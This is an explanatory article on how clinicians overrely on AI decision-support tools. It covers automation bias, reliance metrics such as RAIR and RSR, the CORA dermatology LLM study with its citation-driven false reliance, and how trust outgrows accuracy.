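# Overreliance on AI outputs in clinical decision-making

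## What overreliance means in a clinical decision

Overreliance on AI in medicine means acting on a wrong AI output when one's own judgement or available evidence would have led to a better decision. The output may be a mark on a scan, a risk score, a warning about a prescription or a paragraph of advice. Much of the software that produces these outputs counts as clinical decision support because it gives a clinician a finding, prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. Aviation researchers have studied the problem since the 1990s. It now extends to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions in fluent prose.

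*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* uses the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. Suppose she sees a patient with chest pain. She takes his history, examines him, and reads his electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and blood results. He is breathless and has a swollen calf, and she correctly suspects a clot in the lung. Following the department's guideline, she then consults an AI system that advises on chest pain. Its top suggestion is a strained chest muscle. She cancels the scan she was about to order and sends him home with painkillers.

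Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, measured how often real doctors make the same kind of switch. Twenty-six British general practitioners each prescribed for 20 vignettes, or short written patient cases, and could change each answer after seeing computer advice that was right 70% of the time. In 5.2% of the 520 cases, they changed a right prescription to a wrong one. Advice improved the prescription in 13.1%, so the doctors did better overall with the software. But the 5.2% figure understates the danger of wrong advice, because most of the advice was right. If every harmful switch followed wrong advice, such switches occurred in about one in six cases where the advice was wrong.

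### From output to action

After an AI system produces an output, the clinician notices it, judges whether it is credible, checks it or does not, and acts. The doctor in the chest-pain case noticed the suggestion and found it credible. But she failed to check it properly against the swollen calf she had already seen, which fits poorly with a strained muscle.

Problems can also start with what people tell the system. *Artificial Intelligence*, a case report from perioperative medicine, describes a team that consulted ChatGPT about a patient on blood thinners. The patient was receiving the low dose used to prevent clots, but ChatGPT did not have that detail and cited studies of patients on the full dose used to treat clots. The team concluded that the patient should stay on the current drug regimen and did not need a filter in the large vein that returns blood to the heart. A consulting team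 spotted the dose discrepancy. The studies may have been sound, but they concerned a different kind of patient, and only someone who compared them with the drug chart could see that.

Clinicians can also rely too much on AI without accepting bad advice, by missing a problem that the software did not flag. A radiologist who reads mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas may pass over an unmarked tumour because she took the absence of a mark to mean that she did not need to search that area herself.

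### Reliance, bias and trust

To tell whether advice changed a decision, researchers need the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the clinician's final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as overreliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and changes their answer. Underreliance occurs when a person who starts with the wrong answer rejects or ignores correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Relative AI reliance measures how often people do the first, and relative self-reliance measures how often they do the second. When the first answer matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance, because the person might have given the same final answer without the AI.

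Other researchers define overreliance more loosely. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the typical definition as accepting an incorrect output, or delegating a decision to AI when that is inappropriate. This includes people who would have erred anyway, and there can be many of them. Goddard pooled four older experiments, three on computer readings of ECGs and one on medication orders. Clinicians made wrong decisions on 231 of 427 occasions when they had the faulty computer output, and on 172 of 407 when they did not. Under the loose definition, all 231 errors look like overreliance, although a large share would have occurred without any computer. Goddard's weighted estimate was that wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

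Many of these errors come from automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over contradictory information or one's own checking. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. The bias produces commission errors, in which someone follows wrong automated advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The cancelled scan was a commission error, and the unmarked tumour led to an omission error. People take the shortcut because it usually works, and a clinician with automation bias and an accurate system will get most decisions right.

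Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system, while reliance is a behavior. Too much trust can lead to overreliance, but *Show me the evidence* lists other causes, including error and a wish to escape responsibility for the decision. A doctor may think poorly of a tool and still follow it because a guideline requires it. Among Goddard's GPs, general trust in decision support had no significant association with how often they switched answers, but trust in the particular system they were using did influence switching. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, likewise cautions that reliance may vary independently of self-reported confidence. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of how much clinicians rely on a tool in practice.

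Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the term "over-reliance". They argued that it encourages a mistaken view of the causes, and therefore remedies, such as training or new procedures, that do not address all of them. The objection is especially persuasive for omission errors, because an observer cannot distinguish a reader who trusted the software too much from one who was tired, or one who looked carefully and found the image ambiguous.

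### Judging by outcome or by process

Suppose the man with chest pain really had strained a muscle. The doctor would have cancelled the scan on the same weak grounds, and he would have come to no harm. Her reliance on the system would be appropriate if judged by outcome, because the output was right, but it would be overreliance if judged by process, because she didn't check the output against what she had seen. Judging by process is useful for safety work because it can identify a risky habit before anyone is harmed. However, it counts every unchecked acceptance as a fault, even when checking would take more effort than it is worth, as when a doctor accepts a laboratory's blood count without repeating it by hand.

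Judging reliance by outcome also has problems. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that nobody can apply this standard until the outcome is known, and that it can give opposite verdicts on identical decisions. Its example is two loan applications with the same details and the same AI recommendation, where one borrower later defaults and the other repays. Two patients with the same findings and the same risk score could just as easily have different outcomes. The standard also ignores how good people are at the task itself. Suppose an AI is right 10% of the time, and two people can always tell when it is right. Alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%. With the AI, they reach 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). Both show near-perfect reliance by outcome, but the second person still gets 45% of cases wrong.

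The paper favors a third standard, which it calls strategy-graded reliance: a person should accept the AI's recommendation when the AI can be expected to do better than the person, and otherwise reject it. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, and that decision is reasonable even in the rare cases when the AI is wrong. The standard depends on a sound estimate of who is more likely to be right, not on checking the AI's answer, and the paper acknowledges that joint performance may fall when people estimate badly. That estimate can be hard to make in medicine, where a system may do well on the patients its developers tested it on and poorly on patients at another hospital.

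A third definition combines parts of both views by counting a decision as overreliance only if the output was wrong and the clinician could have made a better decision. Under this definition, the doctor who had seen the swollen calf overrelied on the output, but a colleague who followed a wrong output did not if no available information could have exposed the error. Accepting a correct output without checking it is a risk factor for overreliance, but not an instance of it.

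### The systems involved

Clinicians meet AI in several forms, and each gives them something different to check.

AI image readers mark or classify what they find in a scan, a slide or live video. The evidence of benefit is strongest for these tools. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports results from MASAI, a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard two human readers, and reduced reading workload by 44%. A radiologist who disagrees with a mark can at least look at the same spot on the image.

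Risk predictors give clinicians less to inspect. They turn data from the patient's record into a score, such as the likelihood of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez cites a sepsis model already in clinical use that scored 0.63 when outside researchers tested how well it ranked patients, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A nurse or doctor who sees one patient's risk score at a time would have had little way to discover this.

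Drug alerts are older and mostly simpler. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* explains that they use fixed rules and thresholds to warn of interactions or unusual doses. The common complaint about them is underreliance. Frequent alerts that rarely matter cause alert fatigue, and a clinician who dismisses them by habit will eventually dismiss a correct one.

LLM chat tools answer free-form questions, so a doctor can describe a whole case and ask for possible diagnoses. Sánchez found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, and it used GPT-4, a 2023 model since overtaken by far stronger ones. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Underreliance may explain part of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it, but badly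 worded questions from doctors would produce the same result.

Drafting tools write a visit note or a reply to a patient's message. The clinician then edits the draft and relies on it by signing it. Van Zyl (2026) reports in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that reviews of AI scribes, which write up consultations, have found omitted content, statements attributed to the wrong person and invented details. Omissions are the hardest of these errors to catch because the clinician has to remember what the draft leaves out.

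These systems also differ in the input they take. A text-only model takes only text, including typed numbers, while a multimodal model can use several kinds of input, such as text and images, to produce one answer. With a text-only model, the emergency doctor would have to describe the ECG in words, and the model would rely on her reading of it, including any mistakes. A multimodal model could take the tracing itself along with her notes. Both models might return a similar paragraph of prose, but the multimodal model could have misread the ECG itself.

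### From the cockpit to the clinic

Most of these ideas came from aviation. In 1997, as Goddard recounts, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little) and abuse (applying it improperly). Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then put 80 students in a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those who had only the instruments. Many followed the aid even when the instruments contradicted it and they knew it was fallible. The balance of errors varied with the set-up. Skitka's group found more commission than omission errors in two studies, while a 1997 aviation study by Mosier's group found a 55% omission error rate and no commission errors.

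Medical researchers found the same pattern partly by accident. Friedman and colleagues, testing two diagnostic programs in 1999, noticed that doctors added the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases after consulting the software and dropped it in 6%. Errors of omission appeared in computer-aided mammography. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal paper, describes a study in which many readers failed to act on abnormalities that the computer had missed. When images were ambiguous, they took the absence of a prompt as reassurance that the woman needed no further examination.

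*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed this scattered work, selecting 74 of 13,821 papers from several fields. It found that trust, confidence, experience with the task, workload, complexity and time pressure all affected the bias. The review gave medicine a common vocabulary, but its evidence base was thin. According to Goddard's thesis, few of the studies were designed to measure how inaccurate advice affects a user's decision.

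ECRI, an independent nonprofit that works on patient safety, ranks "Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma" first among its ten patient safety concerns for 2026, ahead of reduced access to rural health care (ECRI, *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, 2026). ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* (2026) names overreliance directly and warns that growing dependence on AI tools may erode critical thinking and contribute to automation bias. ECRI and its affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, compile the list from scientific literature, reports of safety events and concerns that people bring to them. The ranking therefore reflects their judgement of what is most pressing, not a count of patients harmed.

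## How reliance is measured

A hospital can easily find out how often its clinicians' decisions match an AI tool's output and how accurate those decisions are, but it cannot tell from either number whether the clinicians overrely on the tool.

Agreement with an AI system fails as a measure of reliance because people often reach the same answer on their own. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed four studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw AI advice and then made a final diagnosis. The 12 radiologists who read knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI 71% of the time but changed only 6% of their answers after seeing its advice, so most of that agreement existed before the AI could have had any effect. Error rates can also differ widely between studies with similarly high agreement. Clinicians who read heart tracings agreed with the AI 79% of the time,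 and those who watched endoscopy videos agreed 81% of the time, but 27% of the agreed answers were wrong in the heart study, compared with 11% in the endoscopy study.

Average accuracy can hide overreliance because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose two groups of doctors read the same 100 scans, and each group gets 70 right without AI. The AI gets 80 right, including 20 that the doctors got wrong, but it is wrong on 10 that they got right. Doctors in the first group keep all their right answers and accept 10 of the AI's 20 corrections. Doctors in the second group copy the AI every time, which fixes 20 errors and introduces 10 new ones. Both groups finish with 80 right answers, but only the second group overrelied on the AI.

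Many researchers judge reliance from final decisions alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, calls this the traditional view and notes that studies commonly use it without an explicit definition. The alternative is to ask people for an answer before they see the AI's advice.

### Three answers, eight patterns

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini give each case a three-digit code for the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, in that order. Each digit is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so there are eight possible codes. The case of the emergency doctor who cancelled the scan would be coded 100, because the doctor's first answer was right but the AI's answer and the final answer were wrong.

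| Pattern | First answer | AI answer | Final answer | What the person did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | right | right | right | kept a right answer that the AI shared |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | dropped a right answer that the AI shared |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | resisted wrong advice |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | gave up a right answer after wrong advice (overreliance) |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | accepted a correction |
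| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | rejected or ignored a correction (underreliance) |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | found the right answer despite wrong advice |
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | stayed wrong, as the AI was |

Cabitza and his co-authors use the older aviation terms "misuse" for pattern 100 and "disuse" for pattern 010. They also measure deference, the share of disagreements in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer, and determination, the share in which the clinician does not. Across six diagnostic tasks and more than 300 medical professionals, pooled deference was 28% and pooled determination was 72%. Deference ranged from 13% among radiologists reading knee scans to 44% among orthopaedic specialists reading spinal X-rays. In these simulations, clinicians ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

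Patterns 111 and 000 are harder to interpret because the person and the AI were both right or both wrong from the start. Cabitza and colleagues try to get around this by asking clinicians how confident they are before and after the advice. Their appropriate reliance score is the share of all cases that count as successes, which are patterns 011, 101 and 001, plus any 111 where confidence rose and any 000 where confidence fell. The pooled score was 28%, but the measure is too harsh for this to be read as the share of decisions in which clinicians relied on the AI sensibly. A clinician who is right, hears the AI agree and remains exactly as confident counts as a failure, and a clinician who starts at the top of the confidence scale cannot become more confident. The score is also unstable, as Campagner and colleagues report 51% overall for a largely overlapping set of studies.

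### Rates

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) avoid the problem by leaving out cases where the person and the AI started out both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues introduced them in 2022. If N011 is the number of cases with pattern 011, and so on, then:

RAIR = N011 / (N011 + N010)

RSR = N101 / (N101 + N100)

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which they kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Both range from 0 to 1, and ideal reliance scores 1 on each. Researchers need to report both because someone who copies every output has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, while someone who ignores every output has the reverse.

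The two rates also explain how advice changes accuracy. People gain a right answer each time they accept a correction, and lose one each time they give up a right answer for a wrong one. So, if people change their answers only in these two ways:

change in accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right and the human wrong × RAIR) − (share of cases where the AI is wrong and the human right × (1 − RSR))

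For the first group of doctors reading 100 scans, the formula gives 20% × 0.5 − 10% × 0, or 10 percentage points. For the second group, it gives 20% × 1 − 10% × 1, also 10 points. The formula separates people's behavior, which RAIR and RSR measure, from the mix of cases they faced. Two hospitals could have identical RAIR and RSR and still get different results from the same software, because their doctors make different mistakes.

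### Technology dominance and influence

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, proposed another set of measures based on technology dominance, the influence an AI system can exert on human judgement. They divide it into a harmful part, automation bias, and a helpful part, algorithm appreciation. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), these measures use odds ratios, whereas RAIR and RSR use proportions. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not, and an odds ratio compares two sets of odds.

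Campagner and colleagues define three of these ratios, with N standing for all the cases:

- AI decision impact = odds of a right answer with the AI ÷ odds of a right answer without it
- Automation bias = [N100 / (N − N100)] ÷ [N101 / (N − N101)]
- Self-anchoring bias = [N010 / (N − N010)] ÷ [N011 / (N − N011)]

An impact above 1 means accuracy improved. An automation-bias ratio above 1 means people gave in to wrong advice more often than they resisted it, and a self-anchoring ratio above 1 means they rejected corrections more often than they accepted them. Some papers report the logarithm of these ratios, so the threshold is 0 instead of 1.

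*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* applied ratios of this kind to primary care physicians and medical students diagnosing middle-ear infections. The overall impact was 1.4, so the advice helped on balance. But the automation-bias ratio was 1.2, and it fell with experience, from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among those with at least 11 years of clinical work. The overall impact alone would not have shown that the students were especially easy to mislead.

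Campagner and colleagues prefer the ratios to RSR and RAIR, partly because the ratios use the whole sample and so could be more precise. This advantage looks small, because nearly all the information about resistance to wrong advice still comes from patterns 100 and 101, and including hundreds of other cases in the formula does not increase those two counts. Campagner and colleagues also say that an automation-bias ratio of 1 corresponds to an RSR of 0, but by their own formula the ratio is 1 when the two counts are equal, which is an RSR of 0.5. When RSR is 0, the ratio is infinite.

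They add two measures of influence. The influence index measures how much closer people moved to the AI. It is the agreement between the AI and their final answers minus the agreement between the AI and their first answers, both corrected for chance. It was 0.27 for the spinal X-rays and about zero for the knee scans, where the raw agreement of 71% had looked substantial. The X-ray figure comes from only seven orthopaedists reading 12 images each. The index also rises whether people move towards right or wrong answers, so a high value may be good or bad. Appropriate influence is meant to fix this by comparing the appropriate reliance score with the score expected if the human and AI decisions were independent. It was slightly below zero across the four studies, but like the score it is based on, it marks people down harshly when their confidence does not change.

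### The CORA study

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used RAIR and RSR to study an LLM that shows its sources. The researchers built an assistant called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, passes the most relevant passages to an LLM and returns an answer with citations. The LLM was Llama-4 Scout, which hospitals can run on their own computers.

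Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own. The researchers never told them whether CORA was right.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts are detailed enough to work out what happened in each combination of first answer and AI answer:

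| Who was right at first | Decisions | Physician finished right | Physician finished wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician and CORA | 473 | 467 | 6 |
| Physician only | 48 | 31 | 17 |
| CORA only | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Neither | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| All | 736 | 608 | 128 |

RAIR was 110/171 (64.3%), and RSR was 31/48 (64.6%). CORA was right and the physician was wrong in 23.2% of decisions, while the physician was right and CORA was wrong in 6.5%. The formula gives an improvement of 23.2 × 0.643 − 6.5 × 0.354, or about 12.6 percentage points. The actual improvement was 11.8 points.

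The difference comes from six decisions. Physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, but only 17 of those changes followed wrong advice. In the other six, CORA had also given the right answer, and the physician switched to a wrong one anyway. The formula leaves these six out because it assumes that people change their answers only when one side is right and the other wrong. The six changes lowered the physicians' accuracy, but they are not overreliance, since CORA's advice was right.

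Under the loose definition, as many as 61 decisions here could count as overreliance, but in 44 of them the physician had been wrong before seeing CORA's answer. Only 17 met the stricter definition.

Underreliance led to more wrong answers than overreliance did. The physicians rejected 61 corrections, over three times the number of right answers they gave up to bad advice, even though RAIR and RSR were almost identical. This happened because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. The physicians would have scored 87.5% if they had copied CORA every time, and 94% if they had accepted every correction and kept every right answer.

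Chanda and colleagues place the physicians in the "appropriate reliance" part of their chart because both rates were well above zero and the physicians relied on CORA selectively. That label is generous, because the physicians with CORA did not outperform CORA alone. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, the framework behind RAIR and RSR recognises appropriate reliance only when the person and the AI do better together than either does alone.

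The same behavior could make physicians less accurate with a weaker assistant. At these values of RAIR and RSR, advice would lower accuracy if cases where only the physician was right outnumbered those where only the AI was right by more than about 1.8 to 1. With CORA, by contrast, cases where only the AI was right were 3.6 times as common as those where only the physician was right.

The study had no group that answered each question twice without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. If a second look were enough to fix many errors, a few of the 44 decisions in which the physician and CORA both started out wrong should have improved, but none did. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the physicians were looking at CORA's wrong answer when they reconsidered, and these may have been the hardest questions.

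### When the citations look convincing

Physicians' reliance on CORA varied greatly with how they judged the citations, which the overall rates don't show. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians who judged that at least one citation supported CORA's answer accepted the correction in 93 of 121 decisions, a RAIR of 76.9%. Those who saw no support accepted it in 17 of 50, a RAIR of 34%.

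Perceived support was, in contrast, associated with less resistance to wrong advice. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions, an RSR of 92%. Those who judged that a citation supported the wrong answer kept their own in 8 of 23, or 34.8%. In 15 of the study's 17 cases of overreliance, the physician had judged that a citation supported the wrong answer.

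Chanda and colleagues call this grounding miscalibration. A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the evidence needed to settle the question, and a busy reader may assume the evidence is there. A citation meant to help the physician check the answer may instead lead the physician to believe it has already been checked.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the main comparison is based on only 23 decisions in one group and 25 in the other. If three of the 23 had gone differently, RSR with perceived support would have changed by 13 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17.2% to 52.6%. The gap between the groups is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size could be very different from the measured one.

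The physicians also judged for themselves which citations were supportive, and good and bad citations were not randomly assigned. A physician who was unsure of her first answer might have been more willing both to find a passage convincing and to change her mind, in which case the citation may not have caused the switch. The researchers tried to limit this by asking physicians to judge support separately from whether they thought CORA was right, and by hiding the names of the guidelines and textbook. But the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, which could have influenced how they read them. A better test would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only concern the same topic. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

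It was also reasonable for physicians to be swayed by a citation. Among the disagreements in which one side was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 where the physician saw support. A physician who knew nothing else would have done well to switch, and switching would count as appropriate under the strategy-graded standard even in the 23 cases where CORA was wrong. Seeing no support was a weaker reason to reject CORA than the physicians seem to have assumed, because CORA was still right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where they saw none. By keeping their own answers in those disagreements, they avoided 23 errors but missed 33 corrections.

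### How accurate does an AI need to be?

Hospitals choosing a system face the reverse problem. They have some idea of how their staff will use it, and they want to know how accurate it must be to keep errors below a target. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to answer this with a simulation. Its main formula is:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

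If a nurse follows an AI 80% of the time and the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the predicted error rate is 8%. In Tajima's model, reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and the difficulty of the task, and generally falls with the nurse's experience. For a novice doing a complex task, the AI needs to be about 89% accurate to keep errors below 10%, and 78% accurate to keep them below 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience doing a simple task, the figures are 81% and 54%. A single accuracy requirement for every user and task would therefore make little sense.

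The figures themselves deserve much less weight. No nurses took part. Tajima based the link between accuracy and reliance on nine data points from three experiments, in which 3,502 people recruited online predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. Tajima assumed the effects of experience and task difficulty, drawing on earlier research. The experiments measured reliance mostly as agreement with the AI, so the model counts people as relying on the AI even if they would have given the same answer without it.

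The main formula makes two further assumptions that matter in practice. It treats nurses as never making mistakes of their own when they override the AI, and it treats them as equally likely to follow right and wrong advice. Tajima relaxes the first assumption with a second formula:

error rate = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − nurse's accuracy)

This changes little for the novice doing a complex task, because the model predicts that novices will follow the AI nearly all the time. If the novice alone is right 60% of the time, the AI accuracy needed for the 10% target rises from 89% to 92%. It matters a great deal for the experienced nurse doing a simple task, because the model predicts that she will override the AI fairly often. If her own judgement is right 70% of the time or less, even a perfect AI cannot bring errors below 10%.

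The second assumption matters more for overreliance. When Tajima assumed that nurses would catch half of the AI's wrong recommendations, the AI accuracy needed to keep a novice's errors on a complex task below 20% fell from 78% to 52%. The required accuracy therefore depends heavily on how well people resist wrong advice, which RSR measures but the speed-dating data could not supply. A hospital would need to measure this among its own staff before using such a threshold to choose a system.

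### What reliance measures miss

*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have become too attached to these measures. It groups trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task under the acronym TRAP. It says all four rest on the assumption that the clinician is making the same decision the AI was built to make, and does so by accepting or rejecting its output.

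Reliance is often harder to classify in real decisions. A doctor may accept the drug an AI recommends but choose a lower dose, or follow only the urgent part of a plan. An AI's wrong diagnosis may prompt a doctor to order a test that finds the right one, but an experiment that stops at the diagnosis would record only the error. Clinicians in a study read every output, whereas on a ward the same output may arrive after they have placed the order. An AI explanation might also prove most useful for something the researchers didn't set out to measure, such as helping a clinician explain a decision to a patient or colleague.

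Much of this criticism applies to CORA. The physicians chose from a list of answers, could not order a test or call a colleague, and had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. That first answer makes it possible to calculate RAIR and RSR, but requiring it may change behavior, since people may be more reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down. If a physician consults an LLM before forming a view, there is no first answer to compare.

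But the objection counts more against using reliance to measure an AI's overall value than against measuring reliance at all. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves do not want to abandon these measures, and call for more realistic experiments that place the AI within the clinician's wider work. Researchers could solve some of the problems by scoring each part of a treatment plan separately, so that accepting the drug and changing the dose count as two decisions. They could also follow a case past the diagnosis to see whether a later test corrected the mistake.

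A tool's other benefits do not cancel the harm from overreliance. A tool that helps doctors talk to patients may still lead them to cancel scans that patients need, and a hospital has to know about both effects. Studies rarely pay too much attention to reliance. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of LLMs in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. If they had measured only accuracy in their own study, they would have reported a gain of 11.8 points and missed the 17 right answers that physicians gave up after wrong advice.

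## How trust grows beyond a system's accuracy

The physicians who tested CORA were using it for the first time, and the experiment required them to look at every passage it cited. A clinician who uses the same tool every working day has less reason to look. In her first week she checks its output carefully and finds it nearly always right. After that, checking a little less is sensible, because other patients need the time. But her checking can fall much further than the tool's accuracy justifies without her ever finding out.

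### Attention moves to other work

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey brought together research on automation bias and on complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that the user assumes is working properly. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, a nurse on a night shift may attend to a drip that will run dry unless she changes it, rather than to a screen of sepsis scores that update by themselves.

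Each skipped check makes the next one easier to skip, because the tool is usually right and nothing bad follows. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, describe this partly as "learned carelessness" and conclude that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs. That makes sense if the problem is attention, since a nurse's skill at reading charts doesn't help if she doesn't open the chart.

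According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once at the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal. One reason may be that an abnormal result usually leads to another test, which gives someone a second chance to notice a mistake, while a normal result ends the testing.

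On this account, an accurate tool can be harder to supervise than a less accurate one. Users stay alert when a tool is wrong about one in three patients, but they get very little practice at catching errors when it is wrong about one in 50.

### The cost of checking

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from healthcare and other fields and found automation bias even in people who had only one task, so competing tasks cannot be the whole explanation. The task was typically a diagnosis, and it had high verification complexity, meaning that checking the output took a lot of mental work. A pilot can check one instrument against another at a glance, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis may have to go back through the history, the examination and the test results, which is most of the work the tool was meant to save.

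Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias depends on cognitive load, the amount of mental effort a decision demands. Their account is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's, because doing several tasks at once and doing one difficult check both use up the same limited attention. However, the evidence for it was patchy, because studies reported automation bias in very different ways and few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group.

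People limit their checking because it can take a long time to find one mistake. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, and a check takes three minutes and always catches an error. A clinician would need 20 checks on average, or an hour, to find one mistake. That hour is worth spending if the mistake would have sent home a patient with a clot in the lung, but not if it would have put a clumsy sentence in a letter, and the clinician doesn't know in advance which kind she will find.

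Experiments on electronic prescribing support part of this account. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured how long people spent reading drug references during simulated prescribing. Participants spent less time on the references when they had computer alerts. When the alerts were wrong, fewer participants opened the relevant reference than when there were no alerts, and those who read less made more errors of both omission and commission.

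But a related experiment, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced a result that the theory does not easily explain. Between 52% and 66% of participants acted on incorrect alerts, depending on the version of the task, but harder prescriptions and interruptions did not make the bias worse. Perhaps this is because even the easy prescriptions required participants to open a reference, and having to make some effort rather than none matters more than having to make a lot rather than some. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so participants had good reason to value the software.

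### What 100 ordinary patients teach

Even a clinician who checks everything can end up trusting a tool too much in the cases where it is weakest. Suppose an AI system that classifies photographs of skin lesions is right 95% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time in a rare subgroup that makes up 2% of patients. Its accuracy in everyone else must then be about 95.7%:

0.98 × 95.7% + 0.02 × 60% ≈ 95%

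A doctor uses the system on 100 ordinary patients and compares each output with a biopsy. She finds about four errors, so she can reasonably conclude that the system is right for between 90% and 99% of similar patients (the 95% confidence interval). None of the 100 patients belonged to the subgroup, so she has learned nothing about the system's accuracy there. If she assumes that the system is equally accurate for everyone, she will trust it just as much for patients in the subgroup.

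In practice, the doctor will see some subgroup patients mixed in with the others. Among 100 consecutive patients, she would see two from the subgroup on average, and she would have a 45% chance of seeing no errors in the subgroup. If she did see one, it would be one of about five errors overall, and she would have little reason to suspect a pattern. She would need about 1,000 patients to see 20 from the subgroup.

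Suppose she is right 85% of the time on her own, in both groups. She makes fewer errors by following the system in ordinary patients, but in the subgroup following it leads to 40 errors per 100 patients, compared with 15 on her own. Yet if she used her own judgement for the subgroup only, her overall accuracy would rise from 95% to just 95.5%, so a hospital that tracked her average would barely notice the problem. Checks in the subgroup would help most and also take the least time per error found. At three minutes per check, finding an error takes an hour among patients in general, but only seven and a half minutes in the subgroup.

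A doctor might avoid trusting the system too much if it lowered its stated confidence on patients unlike those in its training data. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that machine-learning systems may not do so. Given an unfamiliar image, a usually reliable system can still confidently predict that the lesion is probably harmless, leaving a busy clinician with no prompt to consider other diagnoses.

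### Errors that nobody discovers

The doctor in this example had a biopsy for every patient. Most clinicians get much less feedback, and the feedback they get depends on how much they check. Suppose that a check always catches an error, that an unchecked error never comes to light, and that the doctor counts every output as right unless she has found otherwise. For 100 ordinary patients, with four errors among them, she would form these impressions:

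| Outputs she checks | Errors she finds, on average | Accuracy she infers |
|---|---|---|
| all | 4 | 96% |
| half | 2 | 98% |
| one in ten | 0.4 | 99.6% |

The system is equally accurate in every row. As she checks less, she finds fewer errors and the system looks better, which gives her a reason to check even less. Her trust can therefore keep growing after she has stopped learning anything about the system. A mammography experiment created a similar start by making the AI's first ten suggestions all correct.

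Some errors come to light even when no one checks the system's output, but false alarms are more likely to do so than misses. If a system flags a harmless mole, the biopsy comes back clear within days. If it misses a melanoma, the patient may turn up at another clinic a year later, and the doctor who sent her home may never hear of it.

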